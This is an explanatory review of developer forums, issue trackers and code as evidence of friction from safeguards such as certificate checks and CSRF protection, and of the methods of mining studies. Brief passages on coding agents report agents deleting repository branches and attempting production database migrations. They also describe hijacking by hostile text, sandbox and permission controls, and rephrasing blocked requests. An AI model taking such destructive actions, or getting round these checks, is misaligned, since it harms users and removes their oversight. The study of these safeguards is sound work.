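# Developer forums and issue trackers as evidence on safety friction

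## What is safety friction, and where do developers leave a record of it?

Software developers work with mechanisms meant to prevent harm, such as a program checking the identity of the server it is talking to, or an AI system asking before it runs a command. These mechanisms also get in the way of legitimate work, and developers often react in public by asking how to get past an error, filing a bug report, or leaving a line in their code that turns the protection off. Researchers collect these records to learn which protections people struggle with and what they do about it.

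A developer works at a company whose firewall decrypts and inspects encrypted traffic. A Python program that ran at home fails at the office with a certificate error, because the firewall substitutes its own certificate, which Python isn't set up to trust. The developer searches for the error message and finds a workaround on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Setting the environment variable `CURL_CA_BUNDLE` to an empty value stops Requests, a widely used Python library for making web requests, from checking certificates.

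The trick worked by accident. In *CURL_CA_BUNDLE= disables certificate verification*, owtaylor reported it to the maintainers of Requests as a bug, and they agreed and prepared a fix. Users then asked for an official switch to replace it, and one pointed out that the Stack Overflow thread had about 50 upvotes and 29,000 views. The maintainers refused. One did not want to give people "a global hammer to misuse", and another worried that users would set the switch and forget it. When a user asked what to do instead, a maintainer suggested staying on the old version, where the trick still worked.

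The certificate check is a *safeguard*, a technical mechanism meant to prevent harm. *Safety friction is* the time, effort or function that someone doing legitimate work loses because of a safeguard. In this case, the program will not run and the developer spends an afternoon finding out why. A *workaround* is any way of finishing the task without satisfying the safeguard. For example, the developer could download the data at home and have the program read the local copy, which would leave the check on. Emptying `CURL_CA_BUNDLE` is a workaround that also counts as *disabling*, which means switching the safeguard off, for one project or everywhere.

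An *exemption* is a recorded exception that narrows a safeguard for a particular case. For example, the Python package installer pip has an option, `--trusted-host`, that marks one named host as trusted even if it has no valid certificate, while all other hosts must still pass the check. Exemptions can also be applied more broadly. A user complained on GitHub that another tool applied this option by default to every package source in its configuration, which nearly disables the check. Setting `verify=False` in a Requests call falls between the two terms, because it affects only that call but makes the call accept any server.

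Some fixes satisfy the check rather than bypass it. pip's documentation describes an option, experimental when it arrived in version 22.2, that makes pip use the operating system's list of trusted certificates, which will typically include a company's proxy certificate. However, the option needed an extra package, and one of the two usual ways to install it was to download it with `--trusted-host` and use a separate integrity check to catch tampering.

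Python had a similar dispute some years earlier, with a different outcome. From versions 2.7.9 and 3.4.3, its standard library checked certificates by default, which caused trouble on private networks that relied on self-signed certificates (those issued by a server's owner rather than an outside authority). Coghlan, Kuska and Lemburg (2015), in *PEP 493*, a formal proposal for changing Python, described the new default as a barrier to adopting the updated releases. They proposed a function that switches the check off for one running program and an environment variable that does so from outside the program. They also set out a machine-wide settings file, designed by the Linux company Red Hat, for distributors of older releases. These measures applied only to Python 2.7, and they were intended to let administrators install an update without the new check. By contrast, anyone who follows the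 Requests maintainers' advice to stay on an old version misses every later fix to the library.

"Safety friction" is a convenient label rather than an established research term, so the evidence comes from several literatures. One covers the usability of security APIs (application programming interfaces, the functions through which a program uses a library). *Don't forget your classics* (Patnaik, Dwyer and colleagues, 2021) traces 883 recommendations on this and related subjects across 65 papers and 45 years. A second literature catalogs how developers misuse these APIs, and a third mines the records of software projects. Companies that build AI coding tools have also begun to publish their own measurements. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "friction" for the share of harmless actions that a filter blocks (its false-positive rate). That is narrower than the sense used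 here, which includes time lost to safeguards that block nothing.

### The safeguards

**TLS certificate validation.** Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the standard way to encrypt a connection between a program and a server; many developers still call it SSL, the name of its predecessor. Encryption is of little use if the program is connected to an impostor, so the server has to prove its identity. *Secure Coding Practices in Java* (2017), a study of Stack Overflow posts, describes the steps. The site's owner gives identifying details to a certification authority, which validates them and issues a signed certificate. The server presents this certificate whenever a client connects. The client's checks include whether it trusts the authority and whether the name on the certificate matches the server it requested. If the client skips these checks, an attacker on the network can pose as the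 server and read or alter all the traffic (a man-in-the-middle attack). *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023) describes programs whose validation code is inadequate, either because its methods are empty or because it checks only whether a certificate has expired.

**Protection against cross-site request forgery (CSRF).** A browser attaches a user's login cookie to requests for a site, including some that a hostile page on another site has triggered. A forged request to change a password or send money can therefore look genuine. The usual defense is to put a secret token in the site's own forms and reject requests without it. A hostile page cannot read the token, so its requests fail. Developers tend to run into this safeguard when their own script or form omits the token and the server rejects the request. Spring Security, a Java framework, enables the protection by default and lets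 developers turn it off in the configuration.

**Static-analysis warnings.** A static-analysis tool reads code without running it and flags suspicious patterns. Astral's rule *request-with-no-cert-validation* flags the `verify=False` described above. GitHub's *Request without certificate validation* flags the same setting, and GitHub rates the rule's precision as medium, so users should expect some false positives. A developer who disagrees with Astral's tool can silence the warning on that line by adding the comment `# noqa: S501`. The line then records both the disabled certificate check and the exemption from the warning.

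**Permission prompts.** A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands for a developer. A permission prompt asks the developer to approve an action before the agent carries it out. In Manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows these prompts before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead. Recent versions start terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode unless a setting overrides it, so a complaint about constant prompts may describe a default that has since changed. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of prompts and uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way the prompts wear people down.

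**Sandboxes.** A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach once they run. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the technical boundary, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask before crossing it. By default, Codex can edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there. A user can disable both controls by choosing full access, or write an exemption, a rule that allows one kind of command outside the boundary. Sandboxes can cause friction even without a false positive. On Linux, a Codex user first has to install a helper program, and on some distributions may also have to relax a restriction in AppArmor, a Linux security module, before the sandbox will start.

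A **safety classifier** is an automated filter that flags or blocks requests to an AI model that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes filters that block cybersecurity requests such as developing ransomware. Much legitimate security work resembles an attack, so the company also runs a Cyber Verification Program that reduces blocks for verified security professionals. Since October 2026, it has offered three levels of access. This access is also an exemption, but the vendor has to grant it to a person, while a programmer can write a `noqa` comment without asking anyone.

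### Security and the wider sense of safety

Certificate validation and CSRF protection are security measures, which protect against attackers. Safety in the wider sense also covers harm that no attacker intends. Anthropic lists four reasons why a coding agent might do something dangerous, and only the hijacking involves an attacker: the agent is overeager, misjudges what an action will affect, is hijacked by hostile text in a file or web page, or pursues a goal of its own. The company's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that attempted to run migrations on a production database. Permission prompts and sandboxes guard against both accidents like these and attacks.

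Classifiers for cybersecurity requests also differ in whom they protect. A certificate check protects the developer and the people who use the developer's program, whereas a cyber classifier treats the user as a possible attacker and protects other people. Developers can delete a certificate check from their own code, but the vendor controls the classifier, so users whose requests are blocked can only rephrase them, try a different model, or apply for an exemption. Findings about disabled certificate checks are therefore, on their own, fairly weak evidence of how people will respond to a blocked request.

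### Three kinds of trace

A *trace* is a record left behind by ordinary work rather than made for research. Traces appeal to researchers because the developer was trying to get something done, not answering a researcher's questions. A *mining study* collects and classifies large numbers of traces.

Questions and forum posts show what people say they are stuck on. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, a user writes that most prompts end in a notice that they triggered restrictions on cyber content. The user then tried to register for an exemption, learned that the request had to go through Cursor, and found no option for it there. A count of blocked requests would not capture that second obstacle. But the post does not establish that the blocked work was harmless, and posts are generally weak evidence of what happened next. *Secure Coding Practices in Java*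 quotes a developer who bypassed certificate checks and explained, "I needed a quick solution for debugging purposes only". The post does not show whether the code was used only for debugging.

Issue trackers, the public lists where users report bugs and request features, show what people want changed and often record the maintainers' reasons. In the thread that owtaylor opened, one user asked for a global off switch because a test environment used deliberately invalid certificates. Another argued that servers inside an isolated private network don't need to verify each other. When a third warned that the fix would break many automated build pipelines, especially in companies, a maintainer replied that large attacks often combine flaws that each seemed too small to be worth fixing. Some issues ask for a safeguard to be fixed or strengthened rather than relaxed. owtaylor wanted the certificate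 check to work properly, and the user who objected to the blanket use of `--trusted-host` wanted more protection.

Code and settings show what developers did, such as adding `verify=False`, a comment that silences a warning, an environment variable in a deployment file, or a line that keeps Requests at an old version. These traces seldom include a reason, and the same `verify=False` might be in a payment system or in a test that runs only on one laptop. They also exist only when the developer's action is recorded in a file that others can read. For example, Claude Code ignores a project's own settings files if they are set to turn off permission prompts altogether. A user who wants to do this has to use a personal settings file or a command-line option, neither of which normally ends up in a public repository.

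Researchers can combine different kinds of records. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched 1.3 million Android apps for copies of security-related code from Stack Overflow posts, connecting the advice people read to the software they shipped.

Researchers have treated such records as data for about two decades. Projects had long kept their history for practical reasons, such as recovering an old version of a file or checking the status of a defect. The first workshop on mining software repositories, MSR 2004, met in Edinburgh on 25 May 2004 alongside a large software engineering conference. It had become a working conference by 2008, according to DBLP, a computer science bibliography. *Report on MSR 2004*, by Hassan, Holt and Mockus, counts 38 submissions from 14 countries and names three sources of data: source control systems, defect trackers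 and archived communications between project members. These match the code, issues and posts of later studies fairly closely, although Stack Overflow did not yet exist. The report records that participants were already discussing the unknown quality of the data they extracted, and that much of the work relied on open-source projects because researchers could get access to them.

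## How does a mining study get from raw posts to a finding?

A mining study begins with more posts than anyone could read and ends with a claim such as "a fifth of these questions are about certificates". Researchers choose a source, search it, remove duplicates, draw a sample, agree on a set of labels, apply them, check that different people apply them the same way, and count the posts under each label. A different choice at almost any step would change the number.

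Two studies of cryptography questions on Stack Overflow have three researchers in common, but their results look quite different. *Hurdles for Developers in Cryptography* (Hazhirpasand, Nierstrasz and colleagues, 2021) applied a topic model, a statistical method that groups documents by the words they share, to 91,954 posts and found three topics. *Dazed and Confused* (Hazhirpasand, Nierstrasz and Ghafari, 2021) reports ten themes, which the researchers found by reading 500 posts themselves.

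### Finding the posts

Stack Overflow is a popular source partly because anyone can download its posts or query them with a public tool. But the choice of site limits what a study can find. *Dazed and Confused* notes that questions about attacks may be more common on a specialist cryptography site. Whichever site a study uses, it also misses people who never post.

The next step is to search. People who ask questions on Stack Overflow attach tags to them, and *Hurdles for Developers in Cryptography* started from the tag "cryptography", which gave 11,130 posts. Another 2,184 tags appeared alongside it, and the researchers used two ratios to decide which of those to add:

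- *Affinity* is the share of a tag's posts that also carry "cryptography". The tag "encryption" appeared 29,737 times, 3,535 of them with "cryptography", so its affinity is about 0.12. For "C++" the figure is below 0.001.
- *Coverage* is the share of "cryptography" posts that carry the other tag. It removes flukes, such as a tag for an old phone platform that appeared only 11 times on the whole site but happened to appear once with "cryptography".

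Two of the researchers tried various cut-offs, looked at the resulting lists and settled on 0.025 for affinity and 0.005 for coverage. Forty tags passed, and the collection grew to 91,954 posts, more than 80,000 of which did not have the original tag.

Tag searches can still miss most relevant posts. Le, Hin and colleagues (2020), in *PUMiner*, read 385 random Stack Overflow posts and judged 16 of them, about 4%, to be related to security. At that rate, about 700,000 of the site's 17.2 million posts would be related to security, though the sample is small enough that anything from 450,000 to 1.1 million is plausible. The largest earlier collection, built from seven tags, held about 30,000. Le and colleagues used a broad definition that includes questions about login tools, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not a factor of fifteen or more. One post that the seven tags missed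 was about cross-site scripting, a common attack on websites, and was tagged only "php".

A keyword search can miss relevant posts if its list is incomplete. Le and colleagues found that a published list of 127 security keywords omitted "ssh", a protocol for logging in to remote machines, and that this omission could lose 32,216 posts. But adding keywords brings in irrelevant posts, since "exploit" can mean "take advantage of" and a search for "signed" also matches "assigned".

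This is a particular problem for research on safety friction, because someone stuck on a safeguard may not think of it as a security matter. The developer behind the company firewall has a program that won't connect. They paste the error message, tag the question "python" and ask how to make it work, and they may never use the word "security". Routine text cleaning can make this worse. Both *Hurdles for Developers in Cryptography* and *PUMiner* delete everything formatted as code before they analyze the words. Askers often format error messages as code, so this step may remove the most informative line of a post.

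Researchers can search posts for error text or for a setting such as `verify=False`, but this finds only errors they already know about. Le and colleagues instead trained a classifier on known security posts and a large number of unlabelled ones. They tested it on 770 posts chosen because keyword matching misclassified them all. The classifier scored 0.745, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Many studies check only half of this problem. *Exploring Technical Debt in Security Questions on Stack Overflow* is typical. The 2023 study used nine tags to collect 117,233 questions, and two of its authors found that 370 of a sample of 383 were about security. That 97% is the search's *precision*, the share of returned posts that are relevant. It doesn't measure *recall*, the share of all relevant posts that the search returned.

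Removing duplicates is simpler. A post with two of the forty tags appears in two result files, so the researchers keep one copy. Questions from two people about the same error are not duplicates, because each records a separate person's trouble.

### Sampling and labelling

Samples of 383 or 385 posts are common in this literature because researchers use a standard formula to set the sample size. Estimating a share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385 randomly chosen posts, or slightly fewer if the collection is small. The 5-point margin applies to the sample as a whole. *Hurdles for Developers in Cryptography* divided its 383 posts among three topics in proportion to their size, which left about 120 to 140 posts per topic and a margin of 8 or 9 points for each.

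The researchers then need a *codebook*, a list of labels with definitions and examples. Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) describe a common way to build one in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*. Several people separately read some of the material and invent labels. They meet to agree on names, and then each person labels a portion. Once they have seen where the difficulties are, they write formal definitions, go back over their work, and review one another's labels. They settle the remaining disagreements through discussion. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of conversations between developers and coding agents, two annotators kept revising the codebook until they agreed on every label for ten examples.

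### Checking agreement

If two people label the same posts, they will agree on some of them by luck, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of posts the two readers agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance if each kept their own overall rate of "yes" and "no" but ignored the content.

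Suppose two readers judge whether each of 100 posts asks how to disable a safeguard. Both say yes to 20 and no to 60, and each alone says yes to a different 10. They agree on 80 posts, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.80. Each said yes 30% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Camporese and colleagues cite a guideline under which values above 0.4 are moderate, above 0.6 substantial and above 0.8 almost perfect.

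Kappa also depends on how rare the label is. Suppose both readers say yes to 5 posts and no to 85, and each alone says yes to another 5. They agree on 90 posts rather than 80, but kappa falls to 0.44. For this reason, *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates the maturity of AI agents, reports a second index alongside the usual one.

A high kappa means that the readers apply the labels consistently, but the labels can still be wrong. If two readers both assume that every question about `verify=False` comes from someone shipping insecure software, they will agree perfectly, but they will both mislabel the questions from people running a test on a laptop. Kappa also doesn't account for posts that the search missed.

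Both cryptography studies calculated kappa before the readers settled their disagreements, as studies should. *Hurdles for Developers in Cryptography* reports 0.79 and *Dazed and Confused* reports 0.68. The 0.68 is hard to interpret because kappa requires a shared set of labels, but the two readers had each written their own list of themes, and the lists differed in wording and length. The paper does not explain how they matched the two lists.

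### From labels to counts

When a keyword rule or classifier does the labelling, its errors change the count. With estimates of precision and recall, researchers can correct for this:

true cases ≈ flagged × precision / recall

Suppose a filter flags 1,000 posts with precision 0.80 and recall 0.50. About 800 of the flagged posts are real cases, and they make up half of all real cases, so the true number is about 1,600. If precision and recall are equal, the raw count is right because the wrongly flagged posts and the missed ones are equal in number. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives an example of this and warns that it holds only under specific conditions.

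Recall is harder to estimate because it requires checking posts that the filter did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit code, did this for a rule that detects when a model disputes a warning. The study used 40 answers that the rule had flagged and 40 that it had not. Two language models labelled all 80, and one author independently labelled a random 20. The study then reweighted the results to match how often the rule flags an answer overall.

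Such a sample has to be large when the events are rare. Suppose the 1,000 flagged posts came from a collection of 100,000. The 800 missed cases are spread among 99,000 unflagged posts, so a random sample of 385 unflagged posts would contain about three missed cases. Finding three is compatible with roughly 160 to 2,200 missed cases in total, so the corrected total could be below 1,000 or above 3,000.

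Precision also changes with the material. If the same filter runs on another forum where real cases are half as common, it will flag about 600 posts per 100,000, and a larger share of them will be wrong. Multiplying by the old ratio of 0.80 to 0.50 then gives about 960 cases when the truth is 800. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) describes a correction that avoids this:

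true share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Here r is recall and f is the share of irrelevant posts the filter flags by mistake. Both are more likely than precision to stay the same across forums, although they can also change when a forum's users write differently.

### What the topic model and the readers could each detect

*Hurdles for Developers in Cryptography* uses a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together and each post as a mixture of topics. The researchers have to choose the number of topics. They tried every number from 1 to 25 and chose three, based on a statistical measure of fit and their own judgment of whether the word lists made sense. The model outputs only lists of words, so the researchers also had to name the topics. They named the list that included "certif", "server", "openssl" and "error"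 "digital certificate and configuration problems". They labeled one of the other two as programming issues with encryption, and the other as passwords, hashes and basic algorithms.

A model like this covers the whole collection, so it allows broad comparisons. Certificate questions had the most views on average, for example, and questions about programming with encryption took longest to get an accepted answer. But word lists don't explain why people got stuck. The study's explanation, that developers don't know basic concepts or struggle with badly designed libraries, came from the 383 posts that two of the researchers read.

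Researchers who read the posts can pick up distinctions that don't show in the vocabulary. In *Dazed and Confused*, 63 of the 500 posts were about getting two libraries to work together. A typical asker had encrypted something with one library and could not decrypt it with another, because the two had different default settings. Such a post uses much the same words as any other encryption question, so a topic model would probably group them together. Smaller samples allow even closer reading. *Secure Coding Practices in Java* examined just 11 posts on TLS.

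The ten themes also have a weakness in how the researchers chose the posts. They took 25 from each of 20 libraries, regardless of size. OpenSSL had 14,254 posts and wolfSSL had 50, so they read half of the wolfSSL posts and less than 0.2% of the OpenSSL posts. This is a reasonable way to find out what kinds of problem exist, but it makes the totals a poor guide to how common each problem is. Installation trouble accounts for 22% of the 500 posts and certificates for 15%. Weighting each library by its number of posts reverses the order, with certificates at about 21% and installation at 17%. The weighted figures are also uncertain because they depend heavily on the 25 OpenSSL posts.

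Only two of the 500 posts (0.4%) were about attacks. One asked about intercepting traffic when a server uses a self-signed certificate, and the other asked about a weakness in some uses of hash functions. If attack questions were equally rare in the larger collection, its 91,954 posts would include fewer than 400 of them, far too few to show up in a model with three topics.

These results suggest that people who ask about cryptography libraries on Stack Overflow mostly want to get something working. They don't show that developers almost never think about attackers. Each post received a single theme, so questions comparing the security of two padding schemes (ways of filling out a message before encrypting it) went under encryption. The researchers also took only recently active questions with at least one upvote and one answer, which leaves out people whose questions nobody answered. Neither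 study measured how many people would give up a protection to get something working, because neither had a label for it.

### Language models as labellers

Reading is slow, so researchers increasingly have language models apply the codebook. They can test this by checking whether a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (2024), presented at the 2025 mining conference, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues tried six models on ten tasks that people had already labelled. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but also works with more than two labellers. Camporese and colleagues had four models from 2025 apply nine security labels to 263 comments by master's students who had looked for vulnerabilities in code. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a model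 and two people sorted 88 research papers by which of 22 software engineering problems each paper addressed.

| Task | Study | Model with human | Human with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two functions have the same goal? | Ahmed and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Does a code change fix a static-analysis warning? | Ahmed and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Nine security labels on comments | Camporese and colleagues | 0.26–0.61 | 0.97 |
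| Which of 22 problems does a paper address? | *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* | 0.64–0.80 | 0.62 |

The results depend heavily on the task. On research papers, the model agreed with each person at least as well as the two people agreed with each other. On static-analysis warnings, the task closest to safety friction, the 2024 models did little better than chance. Raw accuracy is misleading for the security comments because most labels don't apply to most comments. GPT-5 was right 74% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.26. The human figure of 0.97 is inflated, however, because the human reviewers were checking labels that a colleague had already assigned. Newer models may do better on all of these tasks, but a researcher would have to test them on the data being studied.

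In Camporese and colleagues' test, adding definitions to the instructions raised the models' average kappa from 0.37 to 0.42. Adding more examples and clarifications did not raise it further. Some of the errors were crude. GPT-5 tended to apply a label wherever the word "vulnerable" appeared, and both GPT-5 and Claude sometimes treated phrases like "it is likely that" as signs of uncertainty when the human annotators did not.

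Errors in one direction distort a count the most. Alshaikh, Santana and Xavier (2026), in *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety*, had three models label text from software communities. All three overused the label "Sharing Negative Feedback", in the worst case by a factor of 5.25, and underused "Expressing Concerns". A study that used such a model to count complaints about a safeguard could report several times too many. In *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), a model scored 80 developer prompts on three qualities. Its agreement with human consensus ranged from 0.32 to 0.53, and for one quality it consistently gave lower scores than people did.

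Checking labels with a second model takes little work, and Ahmed and colleagues found that models tend to agree with people on the tasks where they agree with each other. But models also make some of the same mistakes. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) used two model labellers that agreed on about 95% of labels, yet it still lists shared errors as a threat to its results, citing evidence that errors correlate even between models from different companies.

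Small labelling errors can also overturn a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. Using 100 human labels prevented false discoveries better than using 100,000 model labels. The study used political and social text rather than developer posts, but the statistical problem is the same.

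*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes methods in which a model labels everything, people label a subset, and researchers use the differences between the model's and people's labels on that subset to correct the overall estimate. Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections brought false discoveries down to the expected level but made researchers miss real effects much more often.

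### Consent and traceable quotations

People rarely know that their posts are being studied. *Worse Than Spam* (2017), a paper on recruiting developers for surveys, reports a concern that open-source developers probably never intended their work to be research data. An open-source license covers the code, but *Teaching Mining Software Repositories* (2025) notes that the rest of a repository's data often has no explicit license for study. It recommends informed consent and anonymized data, but concedes that this is difficult in a large study. Researchers can't realistically ask 91,954 people for permission.

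Removing usernames doesn't hide people if a search engine can find their words. In *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, Reagle (2022) searched for the original posts quoted in 22 research reports whose sources were meant to be disguised. Three of the reports quoted posts word for word, and Reagle found 38 of their 41 sources. The quotations in the other 19 had supposedly been reworded, but Reagle still found sources for 11 of those reports. In one, the only change was an adjective added to a twenty-word phrase. Reddit is not a developer forum, but Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues are just as easy to search.

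For developers, the risk is often to their jobs. *Should I Get Involved?* (2022) warns that naming repositories lets readers identify people who never agreed to take part, which could hurt their careers. A question about switching off certificate checks at work could embarrass the person who asked it and point an attacker to a weakness in their employer's security.

Protecting people in this way makes it harder for others to check the work. *Dazed and Confused* put its list of selected questions online, and *PUMiner* prints the ID numbers of individual posts, which lets anyone verify the labels but also find the people who asked the questions. If a researcher does disguise a quotation, Reagle's results suggest rewording it thoroughly and then checking, before publication, whether a search still finds the source. The rewording in one of the reports had been tested this way, and Reagle could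 not find any of its eight sources.

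## What do Stack Overflow questions and answers show about protections being switched off?

When developers ask on Stack Overflow how to get past a certificate error, other users often tell them to turn the check off, and many askers accept that answer. Studies published between 2013 and 2019 consistently show this, but they are less conclusive about how common the advice is and whether it explains the disabled checks found in finished software.

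### Disabled checks in finished apps

This research began with software rather than the forum, when two groups separately tested in 2012 whether programs other than web browsers validated certificates. Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, in *The most dangerous code in the world*, found validation "completely broken" in many security-critical applications and libraries, including the toolkits that Amazon and PayPal gave online shops for sending payment details. The other group, led by Sascha Fahl, analyzed 13,500 popular free Android apps and found that 1,074 (about 8%) had code that accepted any certificate or any server name, as Fahl, Harbach and colleagues recall in their 2013 follow-up, *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*. The apps with confirmed vulnerabilities had between 40 and 185 million users. For the follow-up, the researchers also attacked iPhone apps, and 98 of the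 697 that used encrypted connections (14%) leaked sensitive data, even though Apple reviews apps before it sells them.

Some developers broke the check while trying to turn it on. In libcurl, a widely used library for transferring data, the option for checking a server's name took three values. Stenberg (2012), curl's maintainer, replied on a mailing list to *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, a paper by Georgiev and colleagues, under the same title. His reply describes programs that set the option to "true" as if it were an on/off switch. In libcurl, "true" meant 1, but a full check required 2. Georgiev and colleagues had called the interface "almost perversely bad". A search of public code for weakened checks would count these developers along with those who had disabled the check on purpose.

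Fahl and colleagues studied 100 Android and 150 iPhone apps closely, found 82 vulnerable, and wrote to the 78 developers responsible to ask what had happened. Thirty-nine replied, and 14 agreed to an interview. Five of the 14 had been working with test servers that used self-signed certificates. They switched off the certificate check to get rid of the errors and forgot to restore it before release. Three of the five saw the danger once the researchers explained it, but the other two did not. One developer replied that they had inspected the app's traffic, found it properly encrypted and saw no problem, though the app could still have been sending it to an impostor.

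Other developers had never planned to restore the check. One used a self-signed certificate in the released app because certificates from an authority cost money, and thought the forum code only made such certificates work. Another team "just implemented the first working solution we found on the Internet".

The 14 developers interviewed, out of 78, were a small and self-selected group, and many who declined cited their legal departments. But the interviews show, as forum posts don't, that a developer who asks for a bypass just for testing may be sincere and still ship the code with the bypass in it.

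Fahl and colleagues also searched Stack Overflow for phrases such as "android trust all certificates". Most of the answers they found explained how to disable the certificate check without mentioning the risk. These threads had more than 30,000 views, whereas the three threads they found on certificate pinning, a stricter check in which an app accepts only particular certificates, had fewer than 600 in total. The comparison is uneven because people make the first search to get past an error message, while nothing forces them to look up pinning. The search phrases also select for people who already want to disable the check.

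### What 497 Java questions contain

A fairer test starts from questions about security in general. For *Secure Coding Practices in Java*, Na Meng and four colleagues collected 22,195 posts containing the words "java" and "security". They removed duplicates, posts whose question had a negative score, and posts without an accepted answer (the one the asker marks as the solution). They kept only posts with code, which they detected by looking for the words "public" and "class". They then read the rest and discarded irrelevant ones, leaving 497 posts from 2008 to 2016.

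Nearly all the askers, in 472 posts, wanted to implement a feature or fix an error. Only 25 posts were about why a security feature works as it does. More than half of the 472 concerned Spring Security, and most of those were about setting up logins.

The filters affect what the researchers could find. An accepted answer usually means the error went away, so the sample favors advice that works quickly and leaves out everyone who never found a fix. The code filter drops posts that contain only an error message or a configuration file, which is what many people would post when a safeguard blocks them.

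The researchers identified insecure accepted answers on three subjects:

| Subject | Posts examined | Insecure accepted answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRF protection in Spring | 12 | 5 | 15–72% |
| Certificate checks | 11 | 9 | 48–98% |
| Password hashing | 6 | 3 | 12–88% |

The intervals assume that the posts are a random sample. They are not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

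In each of the five CSRF posts, a program had failed and the accepted answer was to disable the protection. One asker reported that this had solved the issue and added, "I have no idea why it was enabled by default". The nine certificate answers recommended accepting all certificates, all server names or both. The hashing answers recommended MD5 or SHA-1, which are too weak for storing passwords, rather than switching a protection off. One asker defended MD5 against several warnings and ranked the common hash functions by strength in exactly the wrong order.

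These subsets are too small to show that four-fifths of certificate questions end with the check turned off, since that share comes from only 11 posts. The paper elsewhere counts 22 posts on SSL and TLS and doesn't explain how the 11 relate to them. If the 22 include the 11 and the rest had no insecure answers, the share would be 41%. Across all three subjects there are 17 insecure answers, or 3% of the 497 posts. The true number may be higher because the researchers left out answers that they only suspected were insecure. The study shows that people give this advice and that askers accept it, but not how often.

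The label "insecure" also leaves out the circumstances. Turning CSRF protection off adds little risk for a service that only other programs call and that doesn't use login cookies. The paper doesn't report whether any of the five askers were running such a service.

Some askers got better advice than they asked for. One wanted to skip the certificate check and allow every server name. The accepted answer instead explained how to put the certificates of trusted servers in a file and have the program check each server's certificate against it.

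That answer takes more work than a bypass, which seems to be a large part of why people accept bypasses. In six posts, a program could not find a valid certificate for the server. The secure fix involves creating or obtaining a certificate, installing it, and making the program find and validate it. Two of the six askers accepted an answer that disabled the check. Unhelpful error messages add to the work. Five other posts were about the encryption error "Illegal key size". The solution was to download two policy files and put them in the right folder, but the error message included neither step.

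*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) summarizes 2016 work by Nadi, Krüger and colleagues. Nadi's team analyzed the top 100 Stack Overflow questions on cryptography and ran a study with 11 developers from the site. They then examined 100 randomly chosen GitHub repositories that used Java's cryptography APIs and surveyed 37 developers. The main obstacles were poor documentation, a lack of cryptography knowledge and badly designed APIs. The readers of cryptography posts in the previous section reached similar conclusions, but this evidence is somewhat stronger because Nadi's team could also ask developers directly.

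### Does the advice end up in software?

A bad answer harms only people who use it. Fischer and colleagues, who searched 1.3 million Android apps for code from Stack Overflow, tried to measure how many apps contained it. They worked in four steps:

1. They took every post with the tag "android" from a March 2016 copy of the site and used a tool that recognizes calls to security libraries. This gave 4,019 pieces of code, or *snippets*.
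2. Two reviewers labelled 1,360 snippets from answers as secure or insecure, and a third settled disagreements.
3. The researchers trained a classifier on those labels and applied it to the whole collection. In its best test run, it caught 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones. It labelled 1,161 of the 3,834 distinct snippets, about 30%, as insecure.
4. They converted the snippets and the apps into graphs that show how data moves between instructions, and looked for close matches. A match also had to share the snippet's constants and the names of its security functions.

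They found an insecure snippet in 196,403 apps, or 15%, including more than 4,000 finance apps. One snippet, an empty *trust manager*, matched 180,388 apps, nearly all of the insecure total. In Java, a trust manager is the code that decides whether to accept a certificate, and an empty one accepts any certificate.

An empty trust manager has no instructions to compare, so the researchers had to identify it by the names of its three methods, which Java requires. Any developer who writes an empty trust manager will therefore produce a match, even if they have never visited Stack Overflow. The figure is good evidence that about 14% of these apps contained code for accepting any certificate, but poor evidence that their developers copied it from the site. The other insecure snippets matched 43,941 apps, or 3.4%.

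Of the 183,268 apps with insecure certificate or TLS code, 182,659 matched code from a question and only 22,040 matched code from an answer, with some apps matching both. People who ask questions often paste in their own code, so some of it may have been in an app before it was on Stack Overflow. Readers also copy code from questions, but copying from bad answers doesn't easily explain these numbers.

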